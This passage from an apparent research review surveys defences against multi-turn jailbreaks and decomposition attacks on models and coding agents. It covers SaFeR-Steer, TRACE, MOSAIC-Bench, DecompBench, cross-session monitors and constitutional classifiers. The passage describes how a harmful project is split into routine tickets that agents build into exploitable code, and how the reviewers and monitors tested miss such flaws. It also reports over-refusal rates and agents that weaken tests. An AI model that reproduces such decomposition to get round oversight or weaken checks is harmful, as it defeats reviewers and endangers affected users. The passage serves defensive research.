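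Most of the earlier conversation sets for general safety training have this limit. They give a model practice at reading a history, but the conversations cannot change in response to what the model says. One example is SafeMTData, which the ActorAttack team released and other researchers used to build training data for X-Boundary, a defence that also works on representations. Another is XGuard-Train, a later set from the X-Teaming team.

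**A late failure may have an early cause.** Working out which step deserves the blame is called credit assignment. Take a harmless conversation of four turns about a freezer:

1. The user asks how to store hourly temperature readings. The model suggests a table, and records the temperatures in Fahrenheit without noting the unit.
2. The user asks for a function that averages each day's readings. The model writes a correct one.
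3. The user asks for a chart, and the model's code draws it properly.
4. The user asks for an alert if the freezer gets warmer than −18 °C. The model compares the stored numbers with −18. A normal freezer is at about 0 °F, so the alert never stops.

A checker would find the fault in the fourth reply, although the first reply caused it. If the checker scores each reply separately, the rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0, and training encourages the model to leave out units. If it gives the whole conversation a 0, training also discourages the correct function and the correct chart. A common compromise is to penalize the earlier replies too, but by less at each step back. If the penalty halves each time, the fourth reply gets −1 and the third, second and first get −0.5, −0.25 and −0.125, so the reply that caused the fault gets the smallest penalty.

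Repeating the conversation many times can solve this problem. The versions in which the model noted the unit will succeed more often, so their average reward will be higher. Correct functions and charts will appear in both successes and failures, so their rewards and penalties will roughly cancel. But this takes many conversations, each several times as long as a single prompt.

**Harmless openings still need answers.** When a gradual jailbreak succeeds, the model's first few replies may have been correct. Penalizing the whole conversation penalizes those replies too, and with enough such penalties the model may learn to refuse the harmless questions that open both attacks and many ordinary conversations. A test of over-refusal that uses single prompts might miss this, because the model could answer a question asked on its own but refuse it partway through a conversation.

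### SaFeR-Steer: a tutor that responds to the model

*SaFeR-Steer* (Hu, Li and colleagues, April 2026) trains models on conversations that change as the model answers. The models are versions of Qwen2.5-VL with 3 and 7 billion parameters, and they read images as well as text.

The team has a language model expand existing single questions about images into conversations. Some are harmless, some have a hidden risky purpose, and some are deliberate attacks. The team keeps the attacks only if they succeed against a fixed model. One AI model then adapts the user's messages to the conversation so far, and another writes careful answers. The team keeps a conversation if every answer is safe enough and the answers are helpful on average. The model is then trained to imitate the remaining 12,934 conversations, which have about six turns each.

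Reinforcement learning then starts from another 2,000 conversations. A model called the Safety Tutor scores each of the student's replies for safety, usefulness and faithfulness to the image and conversation. It also writes the next user message in response to that reply. The student therefore trains on histories that contain its own replies, which fixed recordings cannot provide.

To judge a whole conversation, Hu and colleagues combine the turn scores, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

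R = λ × (lowest turn score) + (1 − λ) × (average turn score)

Including the lowest score prevents several good replies from hiding a bad one. The turn scores below are invented, and λ is 0.5.

| Conversation | Turn scores | Lowest | Average | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helps three times, then gives harmful help | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.375 |
| Needlessly guarded at first, then handles the last turn well | 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 1 | 0.4 | 0.55 | 0.475 |
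| Right throughout | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The conversation with the harmful reply would score higher than the guarded one on the average alone, but including the lowest score reverses the order. The student learns from how far each conversation's score lies above or below its group's mean, here 0.617, so the differences are −0.242, −0.142 and 0.383. (Unlike the GRPO formula in PurpCode, this version does not divide by the standard deviation.) Every reply in a conversation gets the same value. Training therefore makes the three good replies in the first conversation less likely along with the bad one, while it makes similar replies in the last conversation more likely, by a larger amount. The formula makes it harder for good replies to offset a bad one, but it doesn't identify which reply was bad. Because usefulness is part of each score, the student also loses reward for answering the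 opening messages badly.

Hu and colleagues compared the result with models trained on TIS and SPA-VL, existing resources for single-turn safety training. These are the average safety scores of the 3-billion-parameter models, in per cent.

| Training | Single prompts | Conversations |
|---|---|---|
| None added | 48.3 | 12.6 |
| TIS | 73.2 | 26.9 |
| SPA-VL | 73.5 | 23.8 |
| SaFeR-Steer | 81.8 | 55.6 |

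The two columns use different pass rules, which affects the falls from about 73 to 27 and 24. An AI judge gives each reply a safety score from −3 to 3. A single reply passes only with a 3, while a conversation passes if its replies average at least 2.8. A six-turn conversation can therefore pass with one 2 if every other reply scores 3. Suppose 73% of replies score 3, independently of each other. About 49% of six-turn conversations would pass if all the other replies scored 2, and only 15% would if they all scored lower. Scores of 24 and 27 are within that range, so they could occur even if no reply got worse because of the conversation. The harmless opening turns should be easier than the test prompts, so the expected pass rate is probably higher than this estimate, but the scoring must still explain a good part of the fall.

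A refusal that lectures the user scores 2 and a bare refusal scores 0, although neither gives harmful help, so the safety score does not equal 100% minus the attack success rate.

Comparing results within the conversation column avoids these problems. Hu and colleagues trained the same 3-billion-parameter model on single-turn or multi-turn data and gave every version the same conversation test.

| Training data | Imitation only | Imitation and reinforcement learning |
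|---|---|---|
| Single-turn | 21.8 | 17.1 |
| Multi-turn | 41.6 | 55.5 |

Reinforcement learning on single prompts lowered the score, while reinforcement learning on conversations raised it by almost 14 points. Nobody ran a similar experiment on PurpCode, but this result supports the PurpCode team's guess that single-turn reinforcement learning held their model back. The test conversations were produced in the same way as the multi-turn training data, which favours the models trained on that data. But SaFeR-Steer also did well on SafeMT, a test by other researchers, where the attack success rate fell from 41.9% to 16.7% in four-turn conversations and from 33.5% to 20.8% in eight-turn ones.

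Most of the gain came from the worked examples. Without them, the conversation score fell from 55.6 to 24.5. Removing either the tutor's adaptive messages or the special reward lowered it by only 4.5 points. Out-of-date recordings may therefore be a smaller problem than the lack of good conversations to imitate, at least for these models.

The trained 3-billion-parameter model failed on the last turn in 2.6% of conversations, down from 55.7%, but 32.2% still contained an unsafe reply somewhere. A test of only the last reply would have missed nearly all of these conversations.

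It is unclear how much the training increases over-refusal, if at all. The average helpfulness score on conversations rose from 27.1 to 70.3, but under the judge's instructions, a proper refusal of a harmful request counts as helpful. The main results give no separate rate for refusing harmless requests. The harmless conversations in the training data should limit over-refusal, but nobody can tell how well they do so without that rate.

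### TRACE: single prompts with a different objective

In October 2026, Fengpeng Li, Kemou Li and colleagues published *TRACE*, a training method that uses no conversations. It is unrelated to the risk-scoring method of the same name by Miah and colleagues. Its premise is that many different conversations end in similar harmful answers. If training can make those answers unlikely after a plain request, some of the effect may carry over to requests made over several turns.

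The small training set has 400 harmful requests, each paired with a safe reply to encourage and a reply to discourage. The safe replies are short refusals with a median length of 14 words, and only 222 of them are distinct. The method is new in how it distributes the training signal within each reply.

For the safe replies, it compares the original model with a public copy from which someone has removed the tendency to refuse. For the token at position j, the difference is

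r_j = log(probability in the original) − log(probability in the copy)

which is large where the token is characteristic of refusing. The method then gives each token some credit for what follows it:

G_j = r_j + λ × G_(j+1)

The default λ is 0.5. Suppose the differences for "I cannot help" are 1.2, 2.0 and 0.4. Computing G from the last word backwards gives 0.4 for "help", 2.0 + 0.2 = 2.2 for "cannot", and 1.2 + 1.1 = 2.3 for "I". The word "cannot" marks the refusal most clearly, but "I" gets slightly more credit because it leads to "cannot". Training then puts more weight on tokens with high credit. This method assigns credit across the words of one reply, not across the turns of a conversation.

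In the replies to discourage, the method picks up to ten positions where the current model is most likely, relative to the original, to write the recorded token. It penalises both that token and likely alternatives, since penalising the token alone could leave the model free to say the same thing differently. It doesn't penalise the whole reply because that would also penalise harmless words. A further penalty on large training steps is meant to preserve the model's general abilities without extra data.

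Fengpeng Li and colleagues also work out when such training could carry over. They first prove that a good result on single prompts guarantees nothing by itself. Two models can have identical losses on the training data although one never fails in a conversation and the other fails on every turn. With further assumptions, they derive a limit on the expected number of unsafe replies:

risk ≤ [1 − ρ × (1 − e^(2ε − Δ))] × B + L

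B is a risk budget, calculated from the original model's probability of writing unsafe tokens in the conversations that the trained model encounters. ρ is the share of B that the training examples cover, and Δ measures how strongly training suppresses the unsafe tokens. ε is how far the risk in a conversation can differ from the risk after the matching single prompt, and L is any new risk outside the covered part.

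If ρ is 0.8, Δ is 2 and ε is 0.5, the bracket is 1 − 0.8 × (1 − e^(−1)), or about 0.49, so the limit is roughly half of B plus L. If ε is 1, the exponent is zero, the bracket equals 1, and the suppression guarantees no reduction. On this account, training on single prompts helps only as far as conversations resemble them. The experiments did not measure ρ, ε or L, so the formula gives only a possible explanation of why the method worked.

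Across five models, from 1 to 27 billion parameters, and seven multi-turn attacks, the average attack success rate was 29.0% with TRACE, compared with 51.9% for the best rival method on each model. On Llama-3.1-8B, the rate was 59.9% for the untrained model and between 58.9% and 61.7% for the seven rivals, which were trained on the same 400 requests as TRACE. Ordinary single-turn training therefore had almost no effect on multi-turn attacks against this model, while TRACE brought the rate down to 27.1%. One attack, X-Teaming, still succeeded 54.0% of the time on average across the five models.

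The seven multi-turn rates printed for the untrained Qwen-3.5-27B match those for the untrained Llama-3.1-8B to two decimal places. Six of the seven rates for one rival on Qwen-3.6-27B also match that rival's rates on Llama. Copying errors are the most likely explanation. TRACE's rates show no such pattern, but the size of its lead is less certain than it appears in the table. The researchers also chose their settings on Llama-3.1-8B using the same tests they report, which probably makes that model's results look better than they are.

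They measured over-refusal only on Llama-3.1-8B, using the harmless prompts from XSTest. The strength of the penalty on large steps made a large difference. All figures are percentages, and MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

| Penalty setting | Multi-turn attack success | Harmless prompts refused | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 59.9 | 5.5 | 67.8 |
| 0.01 | 31.3 | 12.2 | 67.6 |
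| 0.05 (default) | 27.1 | 17.2 | 66.7 |
| 0.1 | 25.6 | 22.9 | 66.5 |
| 0.2 | 23.6 | 47.5 | 66.2 |

At the default setting, the model refuses about one harmless prompt in six, three times as many as before. The weakest penalty seems like a better choice, since it keeps most of the safety gain with fewer refusals. Raising the penalty from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers attack success by two points but doubles over-refusal. MMLU scores hardly change down the whole column, so anyone who checked only general knowledge would have missed the increase in refusals.

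XSTest consists of single prompts, so over-refusal in conversations remains unmeasured, but one printed conversation suggests that it happens. A user asks about common criticisms of political leaders, then asks which are most common for the current president. The model refuses and describes such criticism as illegal or harmful. The judge recorded this as a failed attack, so the mistake counted in the defence's favour.

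### Choosing between the remedies

The results of SaFeR-Steer and TRACE can't be ranked against each other because the two studies used different models, tests and definitions of success. SaFeR-Steer needs thousands of generated conversations and a tutor model running throughout reinforcement learning, whereas TRACE needs 400 requests, and training Llama-3.1-8B with it took about three hours on one graphics processor.

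Hu and colleagues conclude that safety in conversations requires training on conversations. TRACE is evidence against a claim that strong, since it reduced the success of multi-turn attacks by about half without such training. But its results do not show that training on conversations is unnecessary. For an even comparison, the researchers trained a rival method, X-Boundary, on their 400 single requests instead of its own conversations.

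None of these studies focused on code, and none measured vulnerable code. Only 52 of the 240 goals in the human study concerned cybercrime, SaFeR-Steer's conversations are about images, and TRACE covers harmful requests in general.

Methods that suppress harmful answers may also work less well for code. Circuit breakers and TRACE both require a harmful reply to train on. A gradual conversation usually ends in one, but with decomposition each reply may contain only code that many other programmers need, and training a model to suppress that code would make it worse at programming.

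## Coding agents given a harmful project as separate ordinary tasks

A user who gets parts of a harmful program from a chat model still has to put them together, but a coding agent can do that too. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) describes an agent as essentially a language model that runs in a loop. At each step, the model reads the record so far and either writes text or calls a tool, such as one that edits a file or runs a program. The tool's output is added to the record before the next step.

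An agent's edits to a project's files remain after the session ends, even if the agent has no memory of making them. Suppose an agent is given a ticket (a written description of a programming task) to create a nightly job that empties a folder called "temp". A month later, it is given another ticket to save uploaded photographs in "temp" so that pages load faster. Both requests are reasonable, and an agent that sees one at a time may complete each as asked, but the nightly job will then delete everybody's photographs.

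An attacker can plan such a combination on purpose. MOCHA tests decomposition within one conversation, whereas here the parts arrive as separate tasks.

### MOSAIC-Bench: three tickets and a working attack

*MOSAIC-Bench* (Steinberg and Gal, 2026) contains 199 chains of three tickets. Each ticket reads like routine work on a web application, but the three changes together create a security flaw. The attacker is whoever writes the tickets, such as a dishonest employee. Nobody tells the agent about the harmful purpose. The agent handles each ticket in a new session, where it can read the code written for earlier tickets but not the tickets themselves.

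Each chain comes with a program that tests the result. The program starts an isolated copy of the application with the agent's changes, waits until it responds, and then carries out the attack that the chain was designed to allow. The code counts as vulnerable if the attack works, for instance by reading a file that should be out of reach, and as secure if the attack fails. If the application won't start, the run counts as broken. No language model or static analyser is used to judge the code, which avoids the disagreements among judges that affect other jailbreak studies.

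Steinberg and Gal tested each chain on a version of the code prepared in advance, and kept the chain only if the attack failed after the first and second tickets and worked after the third. They also repeated 100 of the successful attacks by hand and confirmed them all. The test tries only one attack per chain, so code that counts as secure may still have other flaws.

| Agent | Vulnerable | Secure | Broken | Attack success rate |
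|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.3 | 171 | 28 | 0 | 85.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 131 | 55 | 13 | 70.4% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 136 | 58 | 4 | 70.1% |
| GLM-5 | 129 | 58 | 12 | 69.0% |
| Minimax M2.7 | 126 | 67 | 6 | 65.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 123 | 66 | 10 | 65.1% |
| GPT 5.4 | 123 | 76 | 0 | 61.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 117 | 82 | 0 | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 106 | 93 | 0 | 53.3% |

The rates exclude broken runs. Together, the nine agents refused two of roughly 5,400 tickets, both in the same chain. When an attack failed, it was usually because the agent had written safer code than the chain needed, as Claude Opus 4.6 did in 93 cases.

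These rates don't apply to engineering tickets in general. Steinberg and Gal started with about 400 candidate chains and discarded half, mostly because the attack worked unreliably or the division into tickets looked forced. Newer models have also superseded all nine models in the study.

### The same change in a single request

Steinberg and Gal also gave four of the agents the whole change in one request. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never wrote the vulnerable version, while Claude Opus 4.6 wrote it 1.9% of the time, GPT 5.4 9.3% and GPT 5.3 20.4%. The two Claude models mostly refused (78–89% of requests) and the GPT models mostly built the feature without the flaw, but splitting the change into tickets got past both defences.

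Two details complicate the comparison. The four percentages match whole numbers of cases out of 54 (0, 1, 5 and 11) but not out of 199, so the direct test probably covered only some of the chains. The researchers also describe the direct requests as neutral technical specifications, but in the refusals they print, the agent says it was openly asked to add a security flaw. The single request may therefore have revealed the purpose through its wording as well as by combining the tasks.

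To test whether lost memory explains the failures, Steinberg and Gal reran the chains in one continuous session, where the agent could still see the earlier tickets. The success rate fell by 22.6 points for GPT 5.3, 15.4 for Sonnet 4.6, 10.4 for Opus 4.6 and 2.0 for GPT 5.4, and hardly changed for the Gemini and Kimi agents. For GPT 5.3, the gap between tickets and direct requests is 85.9 − 20.4 = 65.5 points, so memory closed 35% of it. The share is between 4% and 26% for Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and GPT 5.4. This appears to be less than Steinberg and Gal claim, since they write that memory closes about half of the gap.

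So these agents made little use of the earlier tickets even when they could read them. SaFeR-Steer's results on conversations suggest that training might improve this, but it can't help in the same way when agents can no longer read the tickets.

### DecompBench: the same harmful task, whole and in parts

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) presents DecompBench, a set of 253 tasks that are openly harmful when stated in full, such as falsifying an audit trail. The agent works in a simulated office with databases, code repositories, messaging and file storage. It gets each task once in full and once in parts, usually about six. The researchers clear the conversation history after every part, so only the agent's changes to the office systems carry over.

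An attack counts as complete only if the outcome passes every check for that task. Fixed rules decide three quarters of the checks, and a language model helps decide the rest. A task given in parts counts as refused if the agent declines any part. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Refused, whole | Refused, in parts | Completed, whole | Completed, in parts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.4 | 14.6 | 0.0 | 42.7 |
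| GPT-5.6-sol | 93.7 | 16.6 | 0.0 | 48.2 |
| GPT-5 | 92.9 | 9.1 | 0.0 | 64.4 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.4 | 6.2 | 0.0 | 68.1 |
| GLM-5.3 | 89.7 | 5.5 | 2.8 | 53.0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.3 | 5.7 | 0.0 | 68.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 23.8 | 1.8 | 15.7 | 32.0 |

Six of the seven models refused at least 88% of the whole tasks and at most 17% of the divided ones. Some refusals of divided tasks may have occurred because individual parts still looked suspicious. Three safety classifiers, shown one part at a time, labeled about 97% of the parts harmless. If 3% of parts look suspicious and a task has six parts, the chance that at least one looks suspicious is 1 − 0.97⁶, or about 17%, which is close to the highest refusal rate for divided tasks.

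Splitting a task into parts also makes it easier to complete. Qwen3-Coder-30B refused fewer than a quarter of the tasks when given them whole, yet it completed twice as many when they were split. This probably explains some of the rise for the other models too, although their refusals make it unclear how many whole tasks they could have completed.

Between 68% and 97% of the failures on divided tasks, depending on the model, came from mistakes unrelated to safety, such as a malformed database command. More capable agents might make fewer such mistakes, but Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-sol completed fewer tasks than smaller models in the same families. Kothamasu and colleagues read the agents' records and attributed this to overthinking.

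DecompBench is weaker evidence about programming than MOSAIC-Bench, since nearly half of its tasks concern audit tampering or financial crime.

### What refusal training can do without the history

In a conversation, a model can learn to use earlier messages as evidence of intent, but clearing the history removes those messages from the input.

In the hypothetical five-part program from the discussion of MOCHA, the attackers' share of users rose from 0.1% at part 1 to 50% at part 4. A model could detect this rise only if it knew that one person had made all the requests. In a fresh session, a request for part 4 could come from anyone who needs part 4. If attackers are 0.1% of those people, the chance that the user is an attacker stays at 0.1%, far below both of the example's refusal thresholds.

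More training doesn't change this. If an attacker and a harmless user send identical requests with identical context, a model has the same probability of refusing each. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities*, work out the price. They assume that nothing the service can see distinguishes an attacker's request from a harmless one for the same function, and that the attacker gets one try. The lowest attack success rate that any defence can reach is then

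1 − B/D

where B is the number of harmless requests it blocks on average and D is the number it would have to block to stop every attack. If 20 harmless users want the same function as one attacker, D is 20. Blocking five of them on average still lets the attack succeed 75% of the time.

In practice, the parts of a harmful project are rarely indistinguishable from harmless requests, and training helps a classifier detect them. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) tested a safety classifier on single messages, using questions about biology and cybersecurity. The paper reports the AUC, which is the chance that the classifier scores a random harmful message above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. After training on similar examples, the AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.89 for ordinary jailbreaks and from 0.60 to 0.76 for the parts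 of divided questions. The trained classifier detected some signs of the original purpose in the parts, but fewer than in jailbreaks.

Training could also teach an agent to write safer code without working out who is asking or why. In MOSAIC-Bench, the third ticket completes the flaw, and by then the agent can read the code from the first two in the project. An agent that checked what its change makes possible elsewhere in the program could find the flaw and avoid it. An honest programmer would want the same check, so it need not increase over-refusal. But the check only helps with vulnerable code, and not with a task like falsifying an audit record, which has no secure version.

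### Reviewing the finished code

A reviewer who sees all three changes together has the evidence that each session lacked. Steinberg and Gal gave the combined changes to ten AI reviewers. With ordinary instructions, the reviewers approved on average 24.8% of the code that the attack program had shown to be exploitable. Access to the whole codebase reduced this to 16.4%. The researchers also told five reviewers to act as attackers and look for a way to exploit the change. The figures below are the percentages of vulnerable changes that those five missed.

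| Reviewer | Changes only | With whole codebase | Told to look for an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21.6 | 9.0 | 3.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 18.1 | 8.5 | 4.0 |
| GPT 5.3 | 24.6 | 13.1 | 5.5 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 59.8 | 70.9 | 11.6 |
| GPT 5.4 | 27.6 | 13.1 | 17.6 |

Telling the reviewers to look for an attack helped all of them. Gemma-4-E4B, a small open model that had approved most of the vulnerable changes, became a fairly good reviewer. GPT 5.4 gained more from seeing the codebase. Under ordinary instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 missed 18.1% of the flaws, although it had almost never written the flawed code when asked for it directly. The attacks were fixed, and an attacker who knew that reviewers had been told to look for an attack might design the tickets differently.

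The set-up also gives the reviewers an advantage over those in many real projects, who review each change as it arrives. The attack does not work until the third change, and a reviewer who looks only at the latest one is in much the same position as the agent that wrote it. The defence therefore needs someone to review the accumulated code periodically, which takes more work and leaves the flaw live until the next review.

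Automatic analysers are a weaker substitute. Semgrep, a widely used one, raised a security warning for 87 of the 199 combined changes. It did well on classic flaws in which untrusted input reaches a sensitive command, but badly on flaws in access control.

**False alarms.** Steinberg and Gal measured false alarms by running the Gemma reviewer on 608 changes that eight open-source projects had accepted. It objected to 28 (4.6%), with rates ranging from zero in two projects to 12% in another. If a company made 10,000 changes and ten of them completed a hidden attack, this reviewer would, at the measured rates, catch about nine of the ten and object to about 460 harmless changes. About 98% of its objections would be false. *From Verdict to Diagnosis* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a GitHub figure of nearly 130 million accepted changes a month in August 2026. At that volume, a 4.6% rate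 would mean about six million false alarms a month. Steinberg and Gal give no false-alarm rate for the larger reviewers, so it is unclear how much of their better detection comes from objecting more often.

A reviewer can also block a bad change because of an unrelated problem, and a programmer who fixes only that problem would leave the real flaw in place. Chen and colleagues compared their own reviewer with CodeRabbit, a commercial one, on twelve real, previously undisclosed flaws. Each blocked ten of the twelve changes. Their reviewer identified and documented the actual flaw in all ten, while CodeRabbit did so in four. The comparison favours their system, because it had found these twelve flaws in the first place. Semgrep's 87 detections may also include some unrelated warnings, because any security warning counted as a detection.

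**Persuasive descriptions.** Whoever submits a change usually also writes its description. *SEVRA-BENCH* (Melo, Fogliato and colleagues, 2026) tested eight AI reviewers on about 1,000 changes that put known flaws back into open-source programs, and varied the descriptions. Some descriptions made approval more likely. The type of flaw also mattered. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 rejected over 80% of the changes with certain injection flaws and correctly named the problem, but did so only 30% and 20% of the time, respectively, for a common kind of memory error. The collection leaves out changes that two cheaper reviewers had both rejected, so the rest are harder than average.

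Human reviewers may not make up for these gaps. *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (2026) examines changes to both a program and the systems that test and release it. Among outside contributors, the odds that a person reviewed such a change were 63.7% lower when an agent had written it. If people reviewed half of the comparable human-written changes, they would review about 27% of the agent-written ones. An agent that also edits the automatic tests can weaken the checks meant to catch its mistakes.

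### Looking across sessions

Reviewing code works when the defender can inspect all the pieces in one project. If the attacker collects the pieces elsewhere, only the company that runs the model has a chance of seeing them together, and it has to connect the sessions first.

Monitors that can read an agent's complete record are good at detecting harmful tasks that have been split into parts. In tests by Pramod and colleagues, the best approach distinguished these tasks from harmless ones with an AUC of 0.95. But the monitors were poor at identifying when the harm began, and often flagged it before the agent had done anything harmful or after the damage was complete.

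Keeping a user's history helps detect a harmful project split into ordinary tasks. In the 2025 study of covert misuse, the researchers stored each user's most suspicious messages and had a language model judge them together. The AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.86 with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 with the smaller trained classifier. Mixing harmless messages in among the harmful ones increased false alarms for every version. The method also depends on the company being able to trace all the messages to one user.

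In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) dropped that assumption. Their monitor groups similar sessions from different accounts and asks a language model to examine a group when enough suspicion has built up. These are the results with different amounts of harmless traffic.

| Harmless sessions per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless sessions blocked |
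|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One session at a time | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Across accounts | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | One session at a time | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |

The gain is moderate, and the researchers report that it narrows as harmless traffic grows very large. On a real service, harmful sessions are presumably much rarer than one in a hundred. The extra checks add almost no delay for about 99% of requests. Outside the laboratory, Anthropic pieced together evidence from separate sessions to identify a 2025 campaign in which attackers used Claude Code against about thirty organisations.

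Giving a model all the records is not enough. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) compared a judge that saw one session at a time with one that read the full log. Both lost about half of their detections when the evidence lay only in the connections between sessions. A version that kept just the 50 most suspicious fragments lost fewer. The test had only 54 scenarios in each set, and its author works for Intrinsec AI, a security company.

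How well this approach can work depends on whether the defender can recognise harmless users. Sun and colleagues calculated what share of harmless requests an ideal defender, which understands every request perfectly, must block to stop every one-try attack. If harmless users return under stable accounts, it must block about 0.8% of harmless requests for the same functions that attackers request. If everyone arrives under a new identity, it must block 17.5%. Repeated tries remove much of the advantage of stable accounts. If the defender blocks 1% of those harmless requests, the attack success rate is 37% after two tries and 92% after sixteen.

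The missing information has to come from outside the requests. Sun and colleagues suggest reliable links between accounts, a cost for opening new accounts, permissions limited to a stated job, and control over where the generated code can run. Each measure burdens innocent users. Identity checks shut out users who can't or won't provide documents. Long-term records expose private code, which many companies would not want a supplier to keep, let alone compare with other customers' work. An alarm based on a group of accounts can block a programmer because strangers made similar requests, even if nothing in the programmer's own session explains the block.

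## How developers protect deployed models against disguised requests

Besides training a model to refuse, a company that sells access to it can put separate safeguards around it. The best documented are classifiers, models that read the traffic and block exchanges that look harmful. Developers train these classifiers on disguised requests as well as plain ones. Most of the published detail comes from Anthropic and concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, not code.

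### Turning written rules into training examples

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts from a written list of rules, called a constitution, that describes both permitted and forbidden content. The rules permit explaining school chemistry, for instance, but forbid helping someone acquire restricted chemicals.

A model without safety training writes requests for every category on the list, then harmful and harmless replies to them. The developer translates these examples, paraphrases them or adds known kinds of jailbreak, sometimes combining several of these changes. A model also uses descriptions of known jailbreaks to write new attacks, some of which span several turns. The developer adds ordinary harmless requests to the training set to help limit false alarms. If a new danger appears, the developer can change the rules and generate new data.

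PurpCode uses jailbreaks to train the model that answers, but developers can also use them to train a separate classifier. An overcautious classifier doesn't change how the answering model writes, and the developer can make the classifier less strict by adjusting its threshold.

The first version used two classifiers. One checked the request, and the other checked the reply as the model wrote it and could stop it partway. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and about 183 actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total. Nobody found a single method that got detailed answers to all ten test questions. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so the test was weak evidence of how a usable product would perform.

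An improved version had a much longer list of permitted content. On an automated test about chemical weapons, it cut the attack success rate from 86% to under 5%. The test included kinds of disguise that the team had kept out of the training data. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000, and the rise was more noticeable for chemistry questions. Compute use rose by 23.7%. The team tested this version only on prepared attacks, not against people trying to beat it.

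Sharma and colleagues also varied the training data. At a fixed false-alarm rate, classifiers generally caught more attacks when trained on more examples and more kinds of disguise. This is more direct evidence that disguised examples help than the PurpCode team's work, which included no such comparison, but it comes from a different subject and a different kind of model.

### Reading the whole exchange

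A reply such as "Yes, twice a day" is hard to judge as harmful or harmless without the question. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) therefore replaced the two classifiers with one that reads each part of the reply together with the conversation before it. This used 50% more compute than the two had, so they looked for ways to reduce it.

The developers first added a classifier that screens all traffic and passes about a tenth of it to a second classifier, which uses more compute. The first classifier can flag requests more readily because a flag leads only to a second check. The developers then replaced the first classifier with a probe, which takes almost no extra compute because it reads representations that the protected model has already computed. In this final system, the probe passes on about 5.5% of traffic, and the decision combines its score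 with the second classifier's.

Training the probe raised a problem familiar from MOCHA. Each training example has one label for the whole exchange, but the probe has to give a score at every token. Two exchanges can begin identically, with only one of them turning harmful later. Ordinary training would push the probe to rate their shared opening as 50% likely to be harmful, even though it is innocent. Cunningham and colleagues instead give position t the weight

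w_t = exp(z_t / τ) / (sum of exp(z / τ) over all positions)

where z_t is the probe's score, averaged over the latest 16 tokens and positive when the probe leans towards "harmful". The setting τ controls how strongly training concentrates on the highest scores, and the team set it to 1. If three positions score −2, −2 and 3, their weights are about 0.007, 0.007 and 0.987. In a harmful exchange, the probe then learns almost entirely from the third position and can go on treating the first two as harmless. In a harmless exchange, the same weighting heavily penalises a confident false alarm. The method does some of the work of MOCHA's turn labels without requiring anyone to mark where the harm begins.

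The team compared four systems. Costs are given relative to the earlier pair. A serious weakness means a single method that drew substantially detailed answers to more than five of eight test questions.

| System | Computing cost | Serious weaknesses per million attempts | Live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and reply classifiers | 100 | 19 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the exchange | 150 | 9 | 0.038% |
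| Cheap classifier, then expensive one | 27.8 | 9 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 5 | 0.050% |

The cost savings are clear, but the robustness ranking is less certain because it is based on only 13, two, five and one weaknesses found in the four systems. If the final system were no more robust per attempt than the first, a result this good would still occur about 15% of the time. The systems also protected different models, and the team changed the questions and rewards between some of the tests.

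Cunningham and colleagues compare the final refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper, but the improvement appears much smaller when measured against the 0.073% they report for the earlier design. The final rate includes correct refusals, so the rate of false refusals is lower. But an average over all traffic can hide a much higher refusal rate for a few people. If 1% of requests concerned chemistry or biology and all the refusals were of those requests, the system would refuse one in twenty of them.

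The argument that it helps to stop most attacks, even if not all, is also weaker for code. Sharma and colleagues argue that a novice making a chemical weapon needs correct answers at many steps and can't tell which answers are wrong. Someone who asks for a program, however, can often run it to see whether it works.

### Sending some requests to a weaker model

Anthropic applied the two-stage design to cybersecurity in Claude Fable 5, which it released in June 2026. Fable 5 adds classifiers to the same model as Claude Mythos 5, which only vetted partners could use at the time. According to the system card for both, Anthropic trained the cybersecurity classifiers by collecting harmful exchanges and creating variants resembling the jailbreaks that worried it most. It then repeatedly added attacks written by automated red-teaming systems. It gave more weight to long agent tasks because these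 make large-scale abuse possible.

When the classifiers flag a request in Anthropic's apps, Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, answers instead, and the app tells the user. For companies that connect their own software to Fable 5, flagged requests are blocked by default with a stated reason, but the companies can choose to have another model answer. The cybersecurity safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models, and users can retry a blocked prompt themselves on a weaker model.

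If a developer can fall back to a weaker model instead of refusing, it can act on weaker suspicion, but harmless users will lose the better model more often. In the example of the five-part program, where helping an attacker was 20 times as bad as refusing a harmless user, the threshold for refusing was a 1/21 chance, or about 4.8%, that the user was an attacker. Suppose a weaker answer is only a quarter as bad for a harmless user as a refusal. If the weaker model gives an attacker nothing useful, the threshold for switching to it is 0.25 / 20.25, or about 1.2%. If it would still do half the harm, the threshold is 0.25 / 10.25, or about 2.4%.

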